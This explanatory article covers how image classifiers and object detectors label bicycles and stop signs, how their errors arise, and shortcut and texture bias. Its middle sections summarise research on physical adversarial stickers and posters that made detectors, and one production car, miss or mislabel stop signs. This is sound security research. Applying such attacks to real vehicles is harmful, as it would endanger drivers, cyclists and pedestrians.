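# Why AI vision systems misrecognise objects such as bicycles and stop signs

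## How does a vision system decide that something is a bicycle or a stop sign?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Two of its standard tools are models called image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier gives a whole image, or a cut-out part of one, a label from a fixed list. An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a score. Automated cars use such models to find cyclists and pedestrians and to read signs and traffic lights. The models can mislabel an ordinary object as something that matters for safety, or miss an object that does matter.

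### From pixels to features

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as one number for brightness or three for red, green and blue. For each label, the simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get that label's score. Each label has its own weights and constant. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a model that sorts 28-by-28-pixel grey images of clothing into ten kinds. With 784 pixel values and ten labels, the model has 7,840 weights and ten constants. It needs a separate score for each label because the labels have no order. If it instead predicted a single number, with T-shirt as 1 and ankle boot as 10, a prediction of 5.5 would be meaningless because it would fall halfway between coat and sandal.

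A single layer of weights is poor at recognising objects in photographs, because moving a bicycle 20 pixels to the left changes nearly every input number around it. Modern networks therefore stack many layers, each of which uses the previous layer's outputs. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the work described here, a layer slides small grids of weights called filters across the image, so that a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. The outputs of these filters are the network's features.

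Researchers have examined the features of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, in some detail. Its first layer consists mostly of filters that respond to colour contrast and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports the same pattern in every vision model examined. Later layers combine simpler features into more complex ones. *Zoom In* describes a circle detector built from curve detectors, and a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. Engineers did not write these features into the model. *Curve Detectors* notes that the model was trained only to label images correctly, and that the curve detectors emerged during training.

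The bicycle score may depend on wheels and frame tubes, and the stop-sign score on a red octagon with white letters, but this is a guess until someone tests it. A network can also come to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the object what it is. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) reports that features progress from edges to textures to objects, but warns that interpreting pictures of these features is subjective, because it usually depends on visual inspection by the people who invented the visualisation method.

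### From scores to a label

The last layer produces one score per label, and these scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. Most classifiers turn them into something like probabilities with a function called softmax. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(label j) = exp(score j) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score q))

where q is the number of labels. Suppose a model has only three labels and an image produces these scores:

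| Label | Score | exp(score) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Stop sign | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

The model outputs "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.66. Confidence here is the score between 0 and 1 that the model gives a label, which may not match the probability that the label is right.

The formula's outputs depend only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 5 from every score in the table gives −3.0, −4.0 and −4.9, but the outputs are still 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. An image that matches all three labels badly can therefore produce the same output as an image that matches one of them well. The outputs must also sum to 1. If the model is given an image of a shopping trolley, it still divides all the probability among the three labels, so it classifies the trolley as a bicycle, a stop sign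 or a person.

Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, describe a risk of nonsense predictions whenever a network is shown a "foreign object", one with no label of its own. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, ran photographs of such objects through networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A picture of rocks was labelled a baseball, and a fish of an unlisted kind was labelled a hammerhead shark. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) reports that a softmax classifier's performance on COIL100, a set of object photographs, fell significantly as the number of unlisted kinds in the test rose from none to 85.

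Bendale and Boult found that rejecting any image whose top confidence is low is a fairly weak remedy, because only a small fraction of unlisted objects produce low confidence for every label. Another remedy is to add a label for "other", but no training set can hold examples of everything that label would cover. Bendale and Boult's own proposal, OpenMax, uses the scores before softmax. For each label, it stores the average pattern of scores from correctly classified training images. A real shark, for instance, also raises the scores of several other sharks and large fish. If a new image gets a high shark score without the rest of that pattern, OpenMax moves probability from "shark" to "unknown". This rejected many of the errors, but Bendale and Boult report that it can still fail when the unlisted object closely resembles a listed one or is too small in the picture to be distinct. *Cascading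 Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still describes conventional networks as confidently placing unknown objects among the known labels.

Instead of softmax, a system can use a separate yes-or-no output (a sigmoid) for each label. Dive into Deep Learning recommends this where several labels may apply to one image. These outputs need not sum to 1, so a shopping trolley could in principle score low on all of them, though this is not guaranteed.

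### How training sets the weights

At the start of training, the weights are typically random and the network's labels are useless. Training consists of showing the network images that people have labelled, measuring the error in its output, and changing the weights slightly to reduce that error. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the image in the table is a bicycle, the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If it is a stop sign, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.42, and if it is a person, the loss is about 2.32. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

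The slope of the loss for each score determines the size of the correction. It equals the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the image was a stop sign, the slopes are 0.66 for bicycle, −0.76 for stop sign and 0.10 for person, so training lowers the bicycle score, raises the stop sign score and slightly lowers the person score. If one step changed the scores by exactly those amounts, they would become 1.34, 1.76 and 0.00, and "stop sign" would become the top label with a probability of about 0.55. An actual step is usually much smaller, and it changes the scores indirectly, by changing the weights. The calculation runs backwards through all the layers, so the filters for edges, curves and wheels change along with the final weights. After many such steps over many images, the network has whatever combination of features lowered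 the loss.

A low loss on the training images proves little by itself, since a large network can fit even random labels. Developers therefore hold back some labelled images and test the finished model on those. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states that errors on this test set are a fair estimate of errors on new images if the training, test and new images are all independent draws from the same distribution, with the same mix of objects, views, places and weather. Without that assumption, or another about how the two mixes relate, the test score can't be used to predict accuracy on new images. For example, a score of 99% on sunny Californian streets can't be assumed to hold in other places or weather.

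A difference between the training distribution and the data a model encounters in use is called distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added images from a video-game engine to its training data, because real labelled images were expensive. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but was "a disaster" inside a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The book does not name the company or give figures, so the story is more illustration than evidence, but the mechanism is sound. The test images had the same defect as the training images, so testing could not reveal it. The same chapter mentions a face detector that passed every benchmark but failed on close-ups where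 the face filled the frame, because the training set had none.

Even within one distribution, an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which objects a model mixes up. Developers use a confusion matrix to see this. It is a table with the true labels along one side and the predicted labels along the other, and each cell holds the share of test images with that combination. The cell for "true label bicycle, predicted label stop sign" gives the rate of that mistake. A model with 99% accuracy could have almost all of its errors in a few cells.

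### From one label to many boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image, but a street scene contains many objects, and a car's vision system has to locate each of them. In an example from a Manning textbook, a classifier outputs the single label "cat" for an image, while a detector outputs four boxes containing two cats, a duck and a dog.

Finding objects is harder than recognising them. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a well-known test with 43 kinds of sign, covers only recognition. Convolutional networks have beaten human performance on it, as Tabernik and Skočaj (2019) note in their review of earlier work in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, but this doesn't show whether the networks could have found the signs in a full scene. Tabernik and Skočaj took on both tasks with 200 kinds of sign in 7,000 images, and reached error rates below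 3%. Their system was meant for making an inventory of road signs for maintenance, where a missed sign matters much less than it does in traffic.

Tabernik and Skočaj's detector, a version of a design called Mask R-CNN, works in stages. A first network proposes rectangular regions and scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. A second network classifies each proposed region and adjusts the edges of its box. The output is a list of boxes, each with a label and a softmax score between 0 and 1. Other designs do all this in a single pass over a grid of positions. In the staged design, the second network cannot classify a small, distant sign if the first proposes no region around it. Tabernik and Skočaj found this happening with small signs, and among other changes they raised the number of regions kept at each image scale, before removing duplicates, from 1,000 to 10,000.

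Detectors of this kind also learn from regions that contain none of the listed objects, which count as background. This loosens the forced choice described above, but it also means the detector can dismiss a real object as background. A shopping trolley, for example, may be labelled a bicycle, or it may be treated as background and left out of the results.

Several proposals usually cover the same object, so the detector needs to measure how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure, intersection over union, is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their intersection over union is only 0.33. To remove duplicates, the detector uses a procedure called non-maximum suppression,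 which the course notes *Overview* describe. It sorts the boxes for a label by score, keeps the highest, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. When two cyclists ride side by side and their boxes overlap heavily, the procedure may delete the box around one of them as a duplicate.

Researchers use the same overlap measure to score detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with a hand-drawn box meets a threshold, often 0.5.

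### Thresholds and the three kinds of error

The list still contains many boxes with low scores, so the engineers have to choose a score below which the system ignores a box. For example, a street might have three real stop signs, which the detector scores at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 (a branch half covers the third). The detector might also give a "stop sign" score of 0.55 to a red poster and 0.20 to a balloon.

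| Threshold | Real signs reported | Missed detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold can classify both the poster and the half-hidden sign correctly, because the poster scores higher. Only a better detector, or extra information from a source such as a map or a second sensor, can fix this. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best setting depends on how much harm each does. If the system is compiling an inventory of signs, a person can check for false detections later. In a car, a false detection may cause hard braking on an open road with traffic close behind, and a missed detection may send the car through a junction without stopping.

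A vision system can make three kinds of error. It can give an object the wrong label, such as calling a bicycle a stop sign. It can fail to detect an object (a missed detection), or report one that is not there (a false detection). When errors are counted separately for each label, a wrong label counts twice, once as a missed bicycle and once as a false stop sign. Published error rates for "bicycle" can therefore combine cyclists the system missed entirely with cyclists it labelled as something else, even though these are very different failures for a car that relies on the system.

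### Where the label enters a vehicle

In the classic design of an automated car, the models described so far are one part of a longer chain. The chain starts with cameras, usually radar, and on many vehicles lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The perception system's software runs detectors on the camera images and combines the results with the other sensors' measurements to produce a list of objects and their positions. Tracking then links the objects in one frame to those in the next to work out each object's speed and direction. The planner uses this list to choose a path, and the control software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

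Tracking objects across frames corrects some detection errors. If the detector misses a cyclist in a single frame, the tracker can carry the last known position forward. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 1.4 metres between frames. Tracking does little for an object that the detector misses in frame after frame. Lidar or radar may still register something solid there, provided that later software does not discard measurements without a label.

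The perception system gives each object a label, which later stages use in two ways. The label helps them forecast how the object will move, since pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars move differently and stop signs do not move at all. It also determines which rules the planner applies, such as stopping at the line for a stop sign or leaving room when overtaking a cyclist. If a bicycle on the road ahead were labelled as a stop sign, the forecast would be wrong even if the bicycle's current position were recorded accurately. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second moves 10 metres in two seconds, but the forecast for a stop sign would leave the object where it was.

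## Do vision systems really confuse bicycles with stop signs?

A web search turns up no documented case of a vision system mistaking a bicycle for a stop sign. The mistake may still have happened, since such a search would miss an entry in a company's test logs or one cell in a published table, but nothing suggests that it is common. Researchers have caused similar errors by deliberately altering signs. The altered signs led detectors to label stop signs as people and as sports balls, and led a classifier to label a turn sign as a stop sign.

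Readers can easily mistake reports of such experiments for reports of accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, holds a copy of IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about a stop sign that a network read as a speed limit sign. The researchers had trained the network themselves on about 4,500 signs and then shown it pictures of signs they had altered. It was not driving a car. Automated cars have also misread signs and hit people riding or pushing bicycles on real roads, but those failures had other causes.

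### Results on ordinary photographs

COCO, a collection of labelled photographs from Microsoft, covers 80 kinds of object, including bicycles and stop signs, so a detector trained on it can give either label to any region of an image. The detector's confusion matrix would give the most direct evidence of whether it confuses the two, because it shows how many bicycles were labelled as stop signs. Even if the detector labelled none of the 300 bicycles in a test set as stop signs, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the usual rule that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.

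The standard score for a detector, average precision (AP), is too coarse to show whether it confuses bicycles with stop signs. Researchers calculate AP separately for each label. They sort all the boxes with that label by confidence, then, at each step down the list, calculate the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, often given in points out of 100.

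In the earlier street example, the detector scores three real stop signs at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, a red poster at 0.55 and a balloon at 0.20. Precision is 1 for the first two signs but drops to 0.75 at the third, because the poster ranks above it. AP is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75, or about 92 points. Without the poster it would be 100, so the poster lowers AP by about 8 points. The balloon has no effect because it ranks below every real sign. AP would still be 92 if the poster had been a bicycle, so the score alone can't reveal which objects the detector mistakes for stop signs.

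In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) used much the same method to measure how much different errors lower a detector's score. They sorted the errors into six kinds, corrected one kind at a time, and recorded how much the average AP over all labels rose. They corrected a wrong label by replacing it with the right one, and a miss by removing the missed object from the count of real objects. The table gives their results on COCO for Mask R-CNN, the staged design that Tabernik and Skočaj adapted for road signs. Its score before any correction was 61.7.

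| Kind of error | Definition | AP points gained by correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box accounts for the object, even a wrong one | 7.0 |
| Badly placed box | Right label, but overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Background | Overlap of 0.1 or less with any labelled object | 4.1 |
| Wrong label | Overlap of at least 0.5, but with an object of another kind | 3.3 |
| Wrong label and badly placed | Overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another kind | 1.2 |
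| Duplicate | A second box on an object already found | 0.2 |

The gains add up to 22.0 points, but the detector is 38.3 points short of a perfect score. The totals differ because correcting several kinds of error together raises AP by more than the sum of the separate gains.

Missed objects lower the score most, by more than twice as much as wrong labels. This ranking depends partly on how much overlap a box needs to count. At a threshold of 0.6, badly placed boxes lower the score by 10.6 points and misses lower it by 7.3. At 0.9, badly placed boxes lower it by 55.1. But wrong labels lower the score less than misses at every threshold Bolya and colleagues tried, and their effect falls from 3.3 points to 0.2 as the threshold rises. For driving, the looser thresholds are arguably more relevant, since a loose box around a cyclist still gives the planner something to avoid.

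The number of labels matters more. The LVIS collection uses the same photographs as COCO but has over 1,200 labels, most of them rare, and wrong labels became the largest error there. (The first version of the paper listed misses as the largest error, because of an oversight in the software that the team later fixed.) On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects, misses were again a major problem. Cityscapes is the closest of these collections to what a car's camera records.

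*TIDE* sorts errors by the detector's final output, which can hide where they began. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of how detectors miss objects, found that the errors *TIDE* counts as bad placement mostly come from the part of the detector that assigns labels. For instance, a detector might propose a good box around a cyclist but score it too low, so that only a worse box survives. Faulty classification may therefore reduce accuracy by more than the 3.3 points attributed to it, even when no cyclist gets the wrong label.

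People also make mistakes when they label photographs. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident errors of each of several kinds. They traced 57 of the background errors to missing, faulty or debatable annotations, such as a mannequin that might or might not count as a person, so these may not have been the detector's fault. Only 7 of the cases where the detector gave an object the wrong label had the same explanation, so nearly all of those were the detector's fault.

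All these figures pool the 80 labels. There are 6,320 ways to mistake one kind of object for another, and mistaking a bicycle for a stop sign is one of them. Mix-ups are probably most common between kinds that look alike, so this one would account for very little of the 3.3 points.

Vision systems can confuse road signs that look alike. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) reports that a School Crossing sign was often misread as a Cycles Crossing sign, and a Speed Limit 20 sign as a Speed Limit 70 sign. In Germany, both crossing signs are red-bordered triangles with a small dark picture inside, so the bicycle in this error is only a drawing on a sign. Gao and colleagues define the risk of an error as its probability times its severity. They consider the crossing error fairly harmless because both signs warn drivers to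 take care, whereas the speed limit error could cause a car to speed. Labelling a cyclist as a stop sign would also be a severe error, because the planner would expect the cyclist to stay put, but pooled results don't show how probable that error is.

### Stickers that fooled a classifier

Most of the evidence that vision systems mislabel stop signs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model give the wrong output. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers would look like ordinary graffiti to a passer-by.

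A computer chose the pattern by a process much like training, but it kept the classifier's weights fixed and changed the pattern to reduce the loss for the wrong label "Speed Limit 45". It averaged the loss over images of the sign from different distances and angles so that a single pattern would keep working as a car approached. The researchers had full access to the classifier's weights, which makes this a white-box attack.

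The stickers caused the intended error in 100% of the images from the laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. Stickers succeeded against a second classifier, trained on German signs, in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames. IEEE Spectrum reports that, in the same research, the classifier labelled a Right Turn sign the researchers had altered as a stop sign in two-thirds of the images and as an Added Lane sign in the rest.

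These results are striking, but the classifiers were easy to fool. The researchers had built both themselves, and the one for American signs was only 91% accurate on its own test set, so it misread about one in eleven signs even without stickers. Both classifiers were also given images already cropped to the sign and could only choose among types of sign, so they could not overlook a sign or call it a bicycle.

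### From classifiers to detectors

A detector is harder to fool because it can propose several regions of different sizes and shapes that cover the same sign, and an altered sign has to mislead it in all of them (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, *ShapeShifter*, 2018). Eykholt and colleagues cite experiments in which Lu and colleagues tried altered road signs on detectors and concluded that the detectors of the time could not be attacked in this way, but by mid-2018 two studies had shown that they could.

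Chen and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO, again with full access to its weights. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white letters easily. They designed one pattern to make the detector label the sign "person" and another to make it label the sign "sports ball". They chose these labels because people and balls are roughly similar to stop signs in size and shape. They designed a third pattern to cause any error at all.

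The detector labelled the first sign a person in 13 of 15 indoor photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at various angles. It labelled the second sign a sports ball in only 6, though it called it a cake in most of the others. It labelled the third a clock in 9, seven times with a confidence of 0.99. Fainter patterns worked much less well, and the "person" version succeeded in only 2 of 15 photographs.

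The team then drove slowly towards the signs in a car park, filming through the windscreen. An unaltered stop sign stood next to each altered one for comparison. The detector found the unaltered sign in every frame of all three drives, but its output for the altered signs was very different.

| Aim of the pattern | Frames | Labelled a stop sign | Given another label | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
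| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball) | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

In 859 of the 1,217 frames (71%), the detector detected nothing where the altered sign stood. Some of these misses came from the third pattern, which wasn't designed to produce a particular label, but even the first two produced more misses (498) than wrong labels (351). Lowering a detector's stop-sign score seems to be easier than raising the score of one chosen alternative and keeping it high from frame to frame.

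Chen and colleagues also showed the 15 indoor photographs of each sign to seven other detectors trained on COCO. The third pattern hardly affected them. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh did in 12. The "person" pattern had more effect, and three of the seven detectors found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer. A pattern tuned to one network can work on another, but the researchers could not predict which networks it would work on.

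The second study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), tested attacks on YOLO v2, a detector that processes the image in a single pass. The attacks used either pairs of rectangular stickers or posters that covered the stop sign. Outdoors, the detector missed the sign in 156 of 215 frames (about 73%) with the posters and in 146 of 230 (63%) with the stickers. Indoors, it missed the sign in about 85% of frames with either method. The study also describes a patch designed to make YOLO v2 detect stop signs where there were none. Mistaking a bicycle for a stop sign would also be a false detection, but here the cause was a specially designed pattern.

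The other half, a false bicycle, comes up in work at the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas. SwRI built software to test how easily patterns could make a detector mislabel or misplace an object, and its example of a wrong label is a truck detected as a bicycle. Changing the label also changed the shape of the box more than any other attack did, because a detector associates each label with certain box shapes. Attempts to move the box were less successful, and the detection disappeared when the researchers tried to shift it by more than 20% of its length or width. SwRI says its researchers then studied how little of a pattern is enough to cause an error, to help make detectors more secure.

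### Tests on production cars

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers built themselves or that anyone could download. Commercial cars have their own networks, whose weights are secret, and other software that processes the networks' output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the altered signs would work on such cars.

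The researchers borrowed or rented four cars of different makes, from model years 2023 and 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. For each combination, they tried three published methods of making a sign undetectable, with patterns designed on two public detectors. They ran each of the resulting 30 tests three times, at 5 miles an hour in sunshine on the roof of a parking structure. A pattern succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. In the same tests with unaltered signs, the cars displayed the sign every time.

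Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, both on the stop sign in the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies tried their patterns on unfamiliar models. One of the successful patterns came from the 2017 method of Eykholt and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct because nobody had released the code. So a production car could be more vulnerable than the research models, although the patterns usually had no effect.

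The team ran each combination only three times, and a pattern that works on half of all approaches would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested one model from each of four. The team also tested only whether signs could be hidden, not whether a car could be made to read a stop sign as something else.

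Wang and colleagues suggest that the low success rate may be partly due to how the cars store detected signs. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object after about three seconds without a new detection, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

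This kind of memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and suppose that an attack works with probability x in each. To hide a real sign, it has to work in every stretch. To create a false sign, it only has to work once:

P(sign stays hidden) = x^m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and five stretches, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3% and the chance of creating one is about 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to their own measurements, the 2017 method's success rate for hiding signs from the detector it was designed for dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%. For a 2019 method that could do both, they calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding signs from unfamiliar detectors and 64.2% for creating false ones.

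The formulas doubtfully treat each stretch as an independent trial. A pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres will often fool it at 15 too, and to the extent that it does, hiding a sign is easier than the formulas imply. The car tests also give only weak support to the memory explanation. The patterns fooled only one car, which had a memory for stop signs, and they all failed on the only car without a memory. At least for stop signs, a simpler explanation is that the patterns did not work on an unfamiliar network, as Chen and colleagues had often found with theirs.

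Sign memory matters for the bicycle example because a car might also remember a false stop sign. The car that memorised stop signs did so after one second of exposure. If its detector mislabelled a bicycle as a stop sign for that long, the car might continue to display the sign after the cyclist had ridden away. This is an inference from tests with real signs.

### From deliberate errors to ordinary ones

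An altered sign proves that a certain input produces a certain error, but it doesn't show how often the error happens without interference, because the researchers searched a huge number of possible patterns for one that works. Ordinary graffiti is not the result of such a search. Chen and colleagues include four COCO photographs of unusual stop signs, with features such as stickers, graffiti or another language. Their detector recognised all four, three with a confidence of 0.99 and one with 0.64. Chen and colleagues hand-picked these photographs, so the results don't give a success rate either, but they do show that the detector can still recognise a sign that looks quite odd.

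Researchers also chose "Speed Limit 45", "person" and "sports ball" as targets, so those results are weaker evidence of which labels a detector tends to confuse with "stop sign". The pattern that could cause any error is better evidence for the detector it was tested on, and it mostly produced clocks, with an occasional cake or bird. "Bicycle" does not appear in the results for any of the three patterns, although it was one of the detector's labels. This suggests that the detector is unlikely to label a stop sign as a bicycle. It is weaker evidence about whether the detector would label a bicycle as a stop sign, since one error can be more common than the reverse.

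Errors that researchers cause deliberately are better evidence of what a network has learned. The altered signs in *ShapeShifter* were still octagons with the word STOP in white letters, yet the detector nearly always failed to recognise them during the drives. It can't have been treating every octagon with those letters as a stop sign, and must have relied partly on colours and textures within the red area that a person would ignore. Such a network could also fail when glare, dirt or an unusual background changes those features.

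When that happens, the most likely result is probably a missed object. Mask R-CNN lost more points on COCO to missed objects than to wrong labels, and the altered signs in the car park went undetected more often than they were mislabelled. A missed bicycle is therefore a more realistic concern than one labelled as a stop sign.

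## Which features of an image does a network rely on?

A network may rely on any feature that helps it predict the label, even one unrelated to what the object is. The training loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label, so it is the same whether a high stop-sign score comes from the octagon or the pole underneath. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of how image models learn to detect which camera took a picture, notes that networks learn any feature that reduces error and are more likely to learn the simpler ones.

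Researchers usually test which features a network relies on by changing one part of an image, such as the background, and checking whether the network's label changes.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by which images they work on. An overfitted rule works only on the training images, so a test on held-out images exposes it. A shortcut also works on held-out images but fails on images from a different distribution. The intended rule works on all three kinds of image.

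In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to classify by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label in training, so nothing in those images favoured the rule the researchers intended.

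A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its filters respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. So a network's design affects which shortcuts it takes. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in four collections of small images. Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them, relied on the shortcuts most, and convolutional networks relied on them least.

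Real data contains accidental shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Suppose a training set contains only stop signs, speed limit signs and red cars. Every stop sign is a red octagon with the word STOP, on a pole at a junction. The speed limit signs are on poles along open roads, and the red cars are waiting at junctions. Redness alone doesn't identify the stop signs, and neither does a pole or a junction. But at least four rules identify them without error: "octagonal", "has the word STOP", "red and on a pole", and "on a pole at a junction". A network that learned any of these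 rules, or a mixture of them, would get a perfect score on held-out images from the same set.

Telling the rules apart requires test images that break the pattern. The table gives each rule's answer to "Is there a stop sign?"

| Test image | Octagonal | Word STOP | Red and on a pole | On a pole at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign leaning against a depot wall | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Round red advertisement on a pole along an open road | No | No | Yes | No |
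| Blue parking sign on a pole at a junction | No | No | No | Yes |
| STOP painted on the road surface | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the octagon rule labels all four images correctly. Researchers test real networks in much the same way. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a misleading feature is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data.

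A network that had learned either of the rules that mention a pole would label a red bicycle chained to a pole at a junction as a stop sign. But a large training set makes such a crude rule unlikely, because it probably contains bicycles near poles and red posters on poles, and every such image raises the loss of a network that relies on the rule.

A few exceptions may not be enough to remove a shortcut. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 stop signs are not on poles, and that the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for the other 990 signs but only 0.01 for these ten. The ten exceptions then contribute most of the loss, about 46 compared with about 10 for the other 990 signs. But the network can reduce that loss by memorising the ten pictures instead of learning to recognise the octagon. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes how networks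 tend to adopt simple features such as colour, texture and background over ones that are harder to learn, and finds that labels with few training images are prone to this.

### Texture and shape

A person can recognise a bicycle from a line drawing, which shows its outline but not the surface of its paint, rubber or metal. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks also rely on shape. They used software that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. With it they made 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. One image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant.

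People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons for object categories, including bicycles. The researchers gave the same images to four networks trained on ImageNet and mapped the networks' labels to the same 16 categories. They counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share of each.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
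|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. There were many of these because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network in which researchers found detectors for curves and wheels. A network can therefore contain features for shapes and still label images mostly by other features.

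Another experiment in the study suggests why. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Small details are thus enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When the networks were trained and tested on these images, the restricted network's score dropped to 10.0%, but ResNet-50 still scored 79.0%. The retrained ResNet-50 also chose the shape in 81% of the cue-conflict answers, up from 22%.

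Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this account. They argue that the patterns in the repainted images carried over colours and pieces of contour from the second object, as well as its texture. The patterns also covered the whole picture, including the background, so the images contained much more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. More broadly, they object that putting the two cues in conflict shows only which one has more influence on the answer. A network could classify these images by texture and still depend heavily on shape in ordinary photographs.

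Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 kinds of object, and tested 20 people on the same images. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffling them. Using a 6-by-6 grid also broke up the smaller parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

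| Feature weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

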